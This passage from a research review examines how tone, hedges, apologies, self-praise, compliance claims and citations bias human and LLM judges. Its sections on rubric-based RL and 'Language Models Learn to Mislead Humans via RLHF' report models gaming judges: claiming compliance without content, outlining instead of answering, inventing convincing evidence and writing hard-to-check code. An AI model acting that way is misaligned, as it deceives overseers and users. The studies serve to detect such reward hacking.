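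Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found clearer evidence that tone affects what people notice. They told language models to be cautious and uncertain, told them to be authoritative and assertive, or gave them no instruction about tone. Crowdworkers checked the responses for several kinds of error, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of responses each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

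| Requested tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive responses contained the most errors, yet crowdworkers found the fewest in them. For every eleven assertive responses that the researchers marked as wrong, crowdworkers marked about one. For cautious responses, crowdworkers marked more than half as many as the researchers did. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which helps explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but not why the crowdworkers found more.

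A separate group of raters also gave assertive responses higher marks for overall quality (correlation 0.68). This is weaker evidence of bias, because the request for caution sometimes made a response less useful. When a user wanted a recipe for sloe gin, one cautious response contained a disclaimer about limited knowledge of the drink and instructions for making regular gin instead.

### Why the human results differ

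Lee and colleagues concluded that, unlike LLM judges, people are not swayed by hedges. Nine people, in three groups of three, judged 100 responses each. One group saw plain responses, one confident and one hedged. The groups were right 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0% of the time, a difference of one judgment out of 300, but the test was too small to rule out a hedging penalty of a few percentage points.

The main difference from Hosking's study is probably the effort needed to check the responses. Lee's participants had the reference answer in front of them, so they only had to see whether a short response matched it. Hosking's crowdworkers had to look facts up in longer texts. They had instructions to use Google or Wikipedia, but they earned 60 pence for checking two responses for seven kinds of error, which is less than three minutes' pay at their typical hourly earnings. Tone may have influenced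 them more because they had so little time to verify the facts.

How the researchers changed the tone also matters, because Lee's participants could skip over an inserted "I'm not sure", whereas the assertive tone in Hosking's study ran through the whole response. Neither study had people choose between two answers that differed only in a hedge, so neither directly measures how a hedge affects human pairwise judgments.

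In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed participants only the opening words of an answer about a capital city, so participants had nothing but tone to go on. They relied on about 90% of the confident openings, about 10% of the hedged ones, and about 90% of the plain ones, which suggests that people read the absence of a hedge as confidence. If so, response B's three plain sentences already sound sure, and adding "I'm certain" would gain little.

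Whether this reaction helps people depends on which statements are hedged. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an AI partner and decided whether to accept what it told them. When the researchers hedged only the AI's errors, acceptance of those errors fell from 59% to 34%, with no clear change for correct statements. In another condition, the hedges followed an estimate of the AI's uncertainty, and only 69% of them were on errors. Acceptance of the hedged correct statements fell from 87% to 49%, though the researchers report no statistically clear differences for this condition.

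### When caution earns credit

A judge assessing safety can reward caution instead of penalizing it. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added an apology, such as "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this", to the start of responses to 576 prompts on subjects such as misinformation and self-harm. In one example, the apology comes before a set of tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. Eleven LLM judges then compared each response with and without the apology and judged which was safer. The correct verdict was always a tie, because the rest of the response was unchanged.

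Nine of the judges strongly favored the apology. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version 97 percentage points more often than the original, and GPT-4o chose it 83 points more often. Command R favored the original by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost neutral. The effect was smaller when the judges compared responses from two different models. Adding apologies to all of one model's responses raised its win rate by 13 points with GPT-4o as the judge and 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo.

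The apology is an extreme stock caveat, because the assistant refuses the request and then fulfills it. It doesn't express doubt about a fact, so the experiment doesn't show that saying "I'm not sure" would make a response seem safer.

A study of image descriptions comes closer to testing ordinary hedges. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, used 96 responses from a test of whether models invent things that are not in a picture. They changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be", without adding or removing any claims about the picture. Three recent judges scored each version separately:

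| Judge | Original score | Score after the changes | Originals marked as hallucinated | After the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.38 | 2.58 | 56.3% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 | 2.29 | 63.5% | 60.4% |

The scores rose by a small but statistically clear amount. The falls in the last column amount to only one to three responses per judge. The hedges may not account for all of the increase, because the researchers also added an opening phrase ("Based on the visual information in the image") and a sentence of filler. A slightly higher score could also be fair, since if the picture contains no dog, "there appears to be a dog" is arguably a smaller error than "there is a dog".

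Liang and colleagues also examined preference labels based on ratings by GPT-4V, an older model that can read images. Among responses of similar length, the preferred ones contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. The difference was largest for "appears to be" (1.85 times) and much smaller for "might be" (1.15 times). The count includes words such as "suggesting" and "indicating", which can introduce an interpretation of a scene without expressing much doubt. The labels may therefore partly reflect a preference for descriptions that interpret the scene more.

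Training on labels of this kind made a small model hedge 2.3 times as often across three tests. On one test, the share of responses with at least one hedge rose from 11% to 55%. An assistant can therefore learn a judge's preference for caution, just as it can learn a preference for confidence.

### Asking for honesty

Some developers tell LLM judges to reward appropriate uncertainty. The honesty prompt in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a confident but entirely wrong answer 1 out of 5, an unconfident and entirely wrong answer 2, and "I don't know" 3. A similar prompt in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) puts correct, confident answers in the same category as answers that express uncertainty precisely. Under these rules, hedging raises the score of a wrong answer but not of a right one, which is close to the ordering that Fein and colleagues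 propose.

A judge can apply such a rule only if it knows whether the answer is right. If it can't tell, it may just reward cautious language, much as a rubric can award points for a disclaimer whether or not it is needed. No published pairwise experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to add hedges to right and wrong answers and then ask judges to reward honesty or calibration, so it is unknown whether such an instruction reverses the penalty in EMBER.

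### Tone in place of checking

GPT-4o, in slightly different versions, rated correct answers lower when they expressed doubt and rated harmful responses as safer when they began with an apology. Reliance on tone explains both results, while a general liking or dislike of hedges can't. Hedged answers are wrong more often than confident ones, and apologies often accompany refusals, so tone is a rough sign of the correctness or safety the judge is supposed to assess.

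Using such a sign is reasonable when a rater has nothing better, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment with opening words. But the judges often had better evidence, such as the reference answer in EMBER's single-answer test and the harmful text itself in the safety test.

Some of the human dislike of hedges may be a matter of taste. An experiment with an honesty instruction could help separate taste from reliance on tone. Raters who relied on tone would favor a hedge on both wrong and clearly right answers, while raters who checked the answers would favor it on the wrong ones and see no benefit in it on the clearly right ones.

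## Responses that say they comply

Response A in the medicine example ends by claiming to have covered everything the user needs to know. A rater can read that sentence quickly, but has to know about the drug interaction to see that it is false. Language models can learn to write such sentences when an LLM judge rewards them. In the clearest measurement, from *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) flagged phrases of this kind in 75.2% of one model's responses after training. When they had the judge regrade those responses without crediting claims alone, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

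The judge in that study scored each response separately, as did the judges in most related work, so it is still unclear how much a claim of compliance helps a response in a pairwise judgment.

### When a claim carries information

A response can claim in a few words that it meets every requirement, however many there are and whether or not the claim is true. Checking the claim takes longer. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a model's invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party, for which the user wanted only five exclamation points. The first draft contains 14, followed by the statement "Total of 5 exclamation points used". Even this easy check takes much longer than reading the statement.

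Such a statement is informative if responses that comply make it more often than responses that don't. By Bayes' rule,

odds of compliance after reading the claim = odds before × P(claim | complies) / P(claim | does not comply).

Suppose that half of all responses comply, and that 60% of those say they comply, compared with 20% of the rest. A response that says it complies then has a 75% chance of complying, up from 50%. If both groups say it equally often, the chance stays at 50%.

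A claim of compliance is more likely to be informative when the writer would face consequences for getting it wrong, as a surveyor who signs a report might. A specific claim can also help by showing a rater where to look. Even a rater who doesn't trust the claim can check "The second sentence covers the bleeding risk" faster than "I have covered everything".

A model in training is not penalized for a false claim of compliance that the judge fails to catch. If claiming compliance raises the scores of good and bad responses alike, training makes the claim more common in both, and it no longer helps distinguish them.

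Responses that praise themselves can even be less likely to succeed. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, recorded how often a small model praised its own responses during the first 60 steps of training. The odds of success with self-praise were 0.53 times the odds without it on instruction-following tasks, and 0.57 times on health questions. If responses without self-praise succeeded half the time, those with it would succeed about 35% of the time. One possible reason is that an extra sentence can break a rule about length or format.

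### How the claims spread in training

Wang, Shi and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models on scientific and technical questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion without explanation, and the score was the weighted share of criteria met.

The researchers compared two ways of preparing a model for this training. In both, a larger teacher model could see the rubric and the student could not:

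- In supervised fine-tuning, the teacher wrote complete answers and the student learned to reproduce them.
- In on-policy distillation, the student wrote the answers. At each word, it learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to the possible next words.

Reinforcement learning then worked the same way for both models:

1. The student writes eight responses to a question.
2. The judge scores each response separately.
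3. Training makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

Suppose seven responses score 0.6 and the eighth, which claims to meet every requirement, scores 1.0. The average is 0.65, so training strongly favors the eighth response, whether it scored higher because of better content or only because of the claim.

The table shows the results after 600 steps.

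| | Fine-tuning first | Distillation first |
|---|---|---|
| Responses flagged for claims | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Average score | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Average score after regrading the flagged responses | 0.404 | 0.889 |

The same judge evaluated both models, so a judge that credits empty claims is not enough to make such claims spread; the model also has to produce them. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model learned them from the teacher, which was instructed to maximize the rubric score. The teacher was also told not to mention the rubric or the scoring, but it could obey that instruction and still describe its answer as complete.

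The problem persisted in a separate run without the instruction to maximize the score, where the fine-tuned model increasingly wrote outlines of answers. When a user asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, one response included the advice to "Discuss the performance implications of defragmentation" and to provide a final answer. The judge gave it 30 out of 30. After 896 steps, a simple rule flagged 42.6% of the responses as outlines, although it can also catch genuine step-by-step advice. Requiring evidence during regrading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

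### A derivation without formulas

One task was to derive a Boltzmann distribution and its partition function under a minimum-separation constraint. The Boltzmann distribution gives the probability of each arrangement of a physical system, based on the arrangement's energy. The partition function, Z, is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The constraint rules out arrangements in which particles are too close together.

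The fine-tuned model's response scored a perfect 1.000, but the published excerpt contains no formulas. It lists the steps of a derivation as if they had already appeared, describes the answer as "at least 7000 words long", and ends with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The length claim is almost certainly false, because 7,000 English words are roughly 9,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the judge could read only 8,192 tokens, including the question and rubric.

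The other model's response to the same prompt gives the partition function as

Z = Σ exp(−β Σ n_i ε_i),

where n_i is the number of particles at site i, ε_i is the energy of a particle there, and β depends on the temperature. The outer sum covers only arrangements in which neighboring particles are more than a distance D apart. The response then gives the probability of an arrangement with energy E as exp(−βE) / Z. It scored 0.648.

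That score may be fair, because the response could lack other parts of the derivation that the rubric requires, but the perfect score for the response without the formulas is a mistake. If a developer turned the two scores into a preference, the response without the formulas would win.

### What the regrading measured

Wang, Shi and colleagues regraded the responses using the same judge with new instructions. They told the judge not to give credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone, and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. They then removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or only asked for an answer.

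About 96% of the fall in the average score came from the judge's new verdicts, and the checks on quotations added little. Qwen3-32B could therefore often tell a claim from the promised content, but didn't do so under the original instructions. Since the researchers changed two instructions at once, it's unclear whether the warning about claims or the demand for quotations caused the change.

Scores fell more for the flagged responses than for the full set on average. The researchers regraded only 3,082 of the 4,096 responses, so those must have lost an average of 0.57 points each. Even if they had all started with perfect scores, their new average would be only 0.43.

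The other model's stable score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers regraded only 1.7% of its responses. Its average could have fallen by at most 0.017, however strict the judge. Some of the fine-tuned model's drop in score might also come from a stricter judge denying credit for real content. Regrading a sample of unflagged responses the same way would show how much.

A second judge, GPT-4o mini, graded every response to 500 new questions and also had to cite evidence. The distilled model still scored higher, but by much less. With 3 billion parameters it scored 0.735 to the other model's 0.682, and with 7 billion it scored 0.829 to 0.815. These responses may come from a different stage of training. GPT-4o mini was also told to withdraw credit only when it was highly confident that a response made claims in place of substance. The fall to 0.404 therefore shows how serious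 the problem became in one run, and scores may fall much less in others.

The claims also made the judge's scores less useful for training. For 41.2% of the questions, all eight of the fine-tuned model's responses received full credit, so on those questions the rubric score did not favor responses with a real derivation over those without one.

### Rewarding self-praise on purpose

An ordinary LLM judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to trace a model's habits to any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues dealt with this by adding a known bias to the judge's score:

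training score = clean score + 0.5 × b,

where b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response and 0 otherwise. The clean score ran from 0 to 1, so a response worth 0.5 could match a perfect one by praising itself. In separate runs, the bonus went to self-praise, particular words, friendly closing phrases or a rigid format.

When the researchers directly asked Qwen3-4B, the model in training, for self-praise, it succeeded in 95% of 300 attempts, compared with 66% for the rigid format. Yet self-praise took 460 to 478 training steps to start rising sharply, while the other features took 68 to 301 steps in the runs where they rose sharply at all. Wang, Hao and colleagues attribute the delay to the early link between self-praise and failure. Learning to do the tasks better pushed the model away from self-praise, until it began earning the bonus.

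Self-praise was easier to detect by comparing responses over time than by looking at them in isolation. The researchers gave an LLM agent the training logs without the clean scores. The agent compared responses from different stages and located the start of self-praise to within six steps in both runs. A simpler monitor that assessed each sampled stage separately raised an alarm 146 steps too early in one run and none in the other.

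The table compares the model before training, after ordinary training, and after training with the bonus for self-praise.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary training | Bonus for self-praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, after training on it | 31.7 | 33.3 | 23.7 |
| Health questions, after training on them | 42.8 | 47.4 | 36.1 |
| Arena-Hard, after instruction training | 10.3 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
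| Arena-Hard, after health training | 10.3 | 10.6 | 8.5 |

With the bonus, training left the model worse at both kinds of task. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult prompts on which an LLM judge compares responses in pairs, so its results give an indirect hint about pairwise judgments. The self-praising model scored two points higher than the ordinary one after instruction training and two points lower after health training. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that pairwise judges may favor some of the habits that models learn this way. But both differences were small, and the models differed in more than self-praise.

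This experiment shows what training does when a judge favors self-praise, but not how common that preference is, because the researchers added it themselves. The regrading by Wang, Shi and colleagues is better evidence that a judge can have this weakness without anyone adding it.

### Earlier reports and remedies

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) examined responses with suspiciously high scores from their early training runs. They found that models were praising the user's question or their own response, as in "The following content is a well-structured and comprehensive response." They began giving a score of zero to any response with either kind of praise, whatever its other merits, and credit this with making training more stable.

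He, Li and colleagues found phrases such as "all instructions are followed" in their model's responses. In their system, a response earned a reward only if the judge marked every criterion as met, so a single claim covering all of them could be very valuable. They trained a better judge and gave every rubric a new criterion that penalized "very verbose self-evaluation". Another new criterion penalized responses that broke off mid-sentence. They report that these changes solved the problem in their experiments.

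A response that omits claims of compliance does not necessarily comply any better. One published prompt asks for up to five number jokes for a kindergarten class, about half of them involving fruit or vegetables. Without the extra criteria, the model explained how each joke met the requirements and said that about half mentioned fruit or vegetables, although four of the five did. With the extra criteria, the model left out the explanations, but all five jokes mentioned fruit or vegetables. The second response is easier to use but follows that instruction slightly less well.

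The two scoring approaches also have different side effects. Giving a zero for any self-praise penalizes a good response for one bad sentence. It also targets particular wording, so a model might switch to another shortcut, such as an outline. Wang, Shi and colleagues instead told GPT-4o mini that a claim "must not erase genuine evidence elsewhere", so the claim should neither raise nor lower the score. This works only if the judge recognizes missing content. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that stronger judges reduce the exploitation of rubrics in general but do not eliminate it.

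*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an earlier case of a similar habit in an assistant that Anthropic researchers trained to be harmless without human labels for harm. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a model supplied the feedback by choosing the more harmless output. With too much training, the assistant produced stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

That phrase reassures the user and makes no claim about the response's quality. But it is just as easy to write, because it expresses concern without showing that the assistant has understood the person's problem. The example suggests that comparisons can also encourage empty signs of quality, although it doesn't show how much the phrase influenced any choice.

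### The missing pairwise test

None of these studies had a judge compare two responses that differed only in a claim of compliance. Related experiments suggest the effect could be larger or smaller than in separate scoring. Tripathi and colleagues found that an assertive style influenced LLM judges more when they compared responses, and a claim of compliance is assertive. But a real formula for Z in one response might prompt the judge to look for one in the other, much as the second dictionary in Hsee's experiment helped students judge the first.

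The design that Lee and colleagues used for hedges would work here too. Researchers would need prompts with requirements that they can check, and two responses to each, one complete and one that misses a single requirement. They would then add either a claim ("This response meets all your requirements") or a neutral sentence of the same length to each response:

| Complete response | Incomplete response | What the judge's accuracy would show |
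|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | Neutral sentence | How well the judge does without claims |
| Neutral sentence | Claim | How much a false claim misleads the judge |
| Claim | Neutral sentence | How much a true claim helps |
| Claim | Claim | Whether the claims cancel out |

Without the neutral sentence, a judge might favor the claim only because it makes the response longer. The judges should see every pair in both orders. They should also score each response separately on a fine scale, so that rounding doesn't hide a small effect.

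Suppose that the incomplete response wins 20% of the time when both responses have neutral sentences, and 35% when it alone has the claim. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the false claim is worth

log(0.35 / 0.65) − log(0.20 / 0.80) ≈ 0.77 points.

With 400 pairs, each percentage would have a standard error of about two points, so an effect of this size would be easy to detect.

Researchers could also test people with the same pairs. One group could judge at normal speed, and another could get a checklist and enough time to use it. If only the first group favored responses that falsely claimed to comply, that would be legibility bias. If people checked that both responses were complete and still preferred the one that claimed to comply, they might simply like a closing summary.

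A further experiment could test whether training on comparisons produces more empty claims than training on separate scores. Some developers already use comparisons as the reward. *Open Rubric System* (2026), for example, does so with rubrics that adapt to each pair of responses. Researchers could start with Wang, Shi and colleagues' fine-tuned model, train one copy on a judge's separate scores and another on the same judge's comparisons, and count the empty claims in each copy's responses.

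## Errors, omissions and other things raters miss

Headings, hedges and claims of compliance can lead raters to prefer a worse response only if the raters overlook or discount its flaws, which they often do. In one experiment, people who had three minutes to check an answer against a long passage approved 65% to 70% of the wrong answers from models trained to earn high ratings.

It is less clear how much expertise helps raters. In one study, law professors preferred AI answers to their colleagues' answers about three-quarters of the time, and simple measures of style explained only part of that preference. But the study had no independent check on which answers were better.

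### Factual errors and bad grammar

Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, tested which flaws lower an answer's ratings most. Crowd workers, expert annotators and LLM judges compared machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Some answers contained factual errors, some were too short, and some had grammatical mistakes. Those with factual errors received better ratings than those that were too short or ungrammatical.

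This doesn't show whether the raters had a low chance of spotting the errors (p_k in the noticing model) or spotted them and gave them little weight (w_k). A rater might notice a wrong date in a thorough answer and still find that answer more useful than two correct sentences.

Wu and Aji's proposed remedy was to ask for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language, and to calculate an Elo rating for each. (Elo ratings turn wins and losses into strength scores, much as the Bradley–Terry model does.) This significantly improved LLM judges' judgments, especially on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowd workers' judgments.

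If an LLM judge finds errors when the question is only about accuracy, it was already able to find them, so it must have neglected accuracy in some way when it gave its overall verdicts. The crowd workers probably didn't know enough to find the errors, and a question about accuracy directs a rater's attention to the facts without supplying them.

Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed most of the errors in assertive responses. They also found that overall preference scores under-represent factuality but reflect most other kinds of error fairly well.

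### Three minutes with a long passage

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people approve wrong answers and whether training on human feedback makes this worse. They used two tasks with known right answers:

- In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Raters had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right.
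- In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and they could run it on tests of their own. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's official tests, of which there were 34 on average.

The 35 raters in the reading task were experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. The ten in the programming task were engineering and computer science students who knew the programming language. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. But the reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 15 minutes at an ordinary pace, so raters in that task could only search for relevant parts.

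The table shows how well the raters judged each model's outputs before and after training. A false approval occurs when a rater judges a wrong output to be right. Wen and colleagues counted false approvals only on questions that the model got wrong both times, so that a change in which questions it got wrong could not affect the result.

| Task and source of the training reward | False approvals before | False approvals after | All mistaken verdicts before | All mistaken verdicts after |
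|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training the models raised the raters' overall approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. After training, raters in the reading task were about as accurate as a coin toss with one version of the model and less accurate with the other.

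The raters were still careful when they judged the trained model. In the reading task they used the full three minutes with both models, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained models' wrong answers had fewer flaws that a hurried reader could catch. In the reading task, the original model sometimes defended one answer at first and the other by the end, while the trained model's arguments were more consistent. Both models invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing. When the trained model used made-up economic figures to support a wrong answer about academic publishing, one rater wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

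In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest official tests, to imitate a rater's quick check. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The model's wrong programs then often passed every test the raters wrote. Such a program may work on ordinary inputs but fail on an unusual one it doesn't handle, so its fault is an omission, like the missing drug warning in the medicine example.

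The trained model's programs were also harder to read. In one case, the original model's program was divided into clear parts and passed 58.3% of the official tests, while the trained model's was a tangle of loops and conditions and passed 26.8%. Both were wrong, but raters could easily find the mistake in the clear program, while the tangled one passed all of the raters' own tests. Clear writing can therefore count against a response by making its faults easier to find.

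Raters in this study judged one output at a time. Seeing a second answer with a different argument might have helped them notice some of the errors, but that answer might also have been just as misleading.

### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original study's code and concluded that its training setup was unrealistic. In the reading task, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before showing it to the model. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the text.

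Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the reward model based on Arena votes, but supplied the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising rewards and falling accuracy did not return. The choice of model or the added reasoning must therefore have mattered too, although they attribute the original result entirely to the missing text.

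The programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that experiment.

Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argue that withholding the passage from the reward model is realistic, because people with limited time can't check a long document either. They also point out that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs.

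The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training on human feedback makes models misleading, but it has less bearing on the raters, who had the passages and still approved most of the trained models' wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat this part of the study. Their experiment also suggests that a judge without access to the evidence has little to reward except plausibility.

### Citations that don't support the claim

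A reader can see that a claim has a citation but has to open the source to check whether it supports the claim. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to citations. Over seven weeks, they collected 12,652 votes on pairs of answers in a section of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web.

They added answer features to the Bradley–Terry model, as Zilinskas and colleagues did with the French votes. Answers with more citations were more likely to win. The coefficient was 0.209, so a lead of one unit on the study's normalized scale would raise an even chance of winning to about 55%.

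To find out whether the citations were any good, Miroyan and colleagues used an automated procedure on about 800 conversations:

1. A language model splits each answer into separate claims and matches each claim with its citation.
2. A program retrieves the text of the cited page.
3. A language model decides whether the page supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant to it.

Voters seemed to reward an irrelevant citation almost as much as a supporting one. The coefficient for the number of irrelevant citations was 0.27, compared with 0.29 for supporting ones. The number of contradicting citations had no clear association with winning, although a reader who checked them should have held them against the answer.

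These are correlations, and Miroyan and colleagues don't claim that the citations caused the votes. An answer that makes more claims tends to have more citations of every kind, so the correlation between irrelevant citations and votes may partly reflect length, which had a coefficient of 0.334. An irrelevant citation also doesn't make a claim false, so some voters may have recognized a good answer without caring about its sources.

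Answers that linked to technical sites, community blogs or social media won slightly more often, and answers that linked to Wikipedia won slightly less often. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers that cited Wikipedia and found that the articles were often too broad for the question or not current enough. In one case, the losing answer to a question about sports news cited Wikipedia, while the winner cited a news outlet with more recent information. It can therefore be sensible for voters to judge a source by the website's name, even if they never open the page.

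Results from two science platforms conflict on how much the number of citations affects votes. On *SciArena* (2025), where researchers compare answers to questions about scientific literature, the coefficient for the number of citations was only 0.039, and voters clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that the number of citations was almost decisive in votes on literature reviews on another platform.

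Some of that preference is reasonable, because a literature review is supposed to cover the literature, and one of the losing reviews cited only five sources. But *OmniScientist* reports that reviews that discussed fewer sources in more depth often lost to reviews with more citations. Together, the two platforms suggest that the number of citations influences voters even when the subject is scientific.

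### Why a convincing explanation may not help

Like a claim of compliance, an explanation helps a reader judge an answer only if explanations of right answers are more convincing than explanations of wrong ones. If training makes explanations of wrong answers just as convincing, a convincing explanation is no evidence that the answer is right.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call the useful quality *error verifiability* and propose a way to measure it. A rater first judges whether an answer is right without seeing the explanation. A rater then judges it with the explanation. The answers fall into four groups:

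| Answer | Verdict without the explanation | What a good explanation should do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepts it | Expose the error |
| Wrong | Rejects it | Leave the rejection in place |
| Right | Rejects it | Persuade the rater to accept it |
| Right | Accepts it | Leave the acceptance in place |

The measure is the average accuracy over the four groups once the rater has seen the explanation:

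v_bal = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄),

where each v is the share of correct verdicts in one group. A rater who accepts everything scores 0 on both groups of wrong answers and 1 on both groups of right ones, for a v_bal of 0.5. Under ordinary accuracy, the same rater would score 90% with a model that is right 90% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and reading to judge answers to 40 competition-style mathematics problems. They judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one. With about 150 verdicts in each condition, the difference is roughly four verdicts and could easily be due to chance. But the result makes a large benefit from explanations unlikely, at least for people who can work on the problem themselves.

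Explanations helped LLM judges much more when the judges had to answer immediately, raising their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. Letting them reason first helped about as much, bringing their accuracy to 85.0% without an explanation.

Later experiments used LLM judges to measure how v_bal changes as models improve. In two families of small models, training greatly increased accuracy but had little effect on v_bal. On grade-school mathematics, v_bal was highest after the models were trained on example answers and fell after they were trained on preferences. Before preference training, one model's explanations helped the judges catch 71.7% of the errors they had missed without them, compared with 60.2% afterward. In a comparison of seven models, the most accurate ones tended to have some of the lowest v_bal scores, mainly because the judges caught fewer of their errors.

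Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes the explanations of wrong answers more fluent, which removes signs that something is wrong. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, because a model that improves stops making its most obvious mistakes, even if its writing doesn't change. Sorting the answers by the verdict they received without an explanation controls for some of this difference, but probably not all of it. Each test also has only 200 questions, so the best models give few wrong answers to measure.

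Making the explanations easier to read did not reliably help. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite them as numbered steps, in a more professional style or in simpler language. On grade-school mathematics, all three versions lowered v_bal for all three models tested. Hedging the answers in which a model had the least confidence made little difference, because a model's confidence was often a poor guide to whether its answer was wrong.

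Adding new information worked better. For mathematics, a model pointed out where each explanation disagreed with other attempts at the same problem, which raised v_bal by 0.024 to 0.083. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones, which raised v_bal by 0.026 to 0.086. In the medicine example, putting response A's list into plainer words would not reveal the missing bleeding warning, but a note that other responses mention bleeding might.

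### What law professors preferred

A rater who knows a subject well should need less help. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 professors who teach contract law from the same textbook. The professors wrote brief answers to the kind of questions students ask after class, such as whether a counteroffer ends the original offer. Two AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions.

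The professors then made 2,918 comparisons without knowing who had written each answer. Each time, they had to choose the answer they would rather give a student, with no ties allowed. When one answer was by a professor and the other by an AI, they chose the AI answer 75.33% of the time. Every professor preferred the AI answers overall, choosing them at least 56% of the time. They flagged 3.53% of AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.06% of their colleagues' answers.

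The researchers removed several of the easiest cues. They told the AI systems to avoid bullet points and gave them a target length based on sample answers from the professors. They also standardized the typography of all the answers, so lists and bold text can't explain the result.

To test subtler kinds of style, Salinas and colleagues measured seven features of each answer and used the differences between answers to predict the professors' choices. The table converts their coefficients into the chance that an answer would win if it were one standard deviation above its rival on one feature and equal on the other six.

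| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.634 | 65% | Yes |
| Confident tone | +0.060 | 51% | No |
| Nuanced reasoning | +0.018 | 50% | No |
| Organization | −0.006 | 50% | No |
| Legal references | −0.058 | 49% | No |
| Ease of reading | −0.262 | 43% | Yes |
| Teaching devices, such as questions | −0.371 | 41% | Yes |

Length was the only feature clearly associated with winning. Confident tone had no clear association, which is some evidence that professors are less susceptible to it than the crowdworkers in Hosking's study. However, counting words and phrases is a crude way to measure tone. The negative figure for ease of reading means that answers with longer words and sentences won more often. The professors may have found these answers more precise or taken difficult prose as a sign of expertise.

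The seven features predicted only part of the AI systems' success. Salinas and colleagues sorted the comparisons into ten groups by the predicted chance that the AI answer would win, and the AI answers consistently won more often than predicted. The gap was largest in the group with the lowest predicted chance. The researchers give no single figure for how much of the preference style explains, but they conclude that the rest is plausibly due to better content.

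The analysis can't establish that, though it is a reasonable guess. The unexplained part includes any aspect of style that the seven features don't capture, such as a polished opening sentence. The explained part may include some content, because a longer answer has more room for an exception to a rule. The AI answers may well have been better, but the professors were told to spend no more than about three minutes on each answer and to avoid research where possible.

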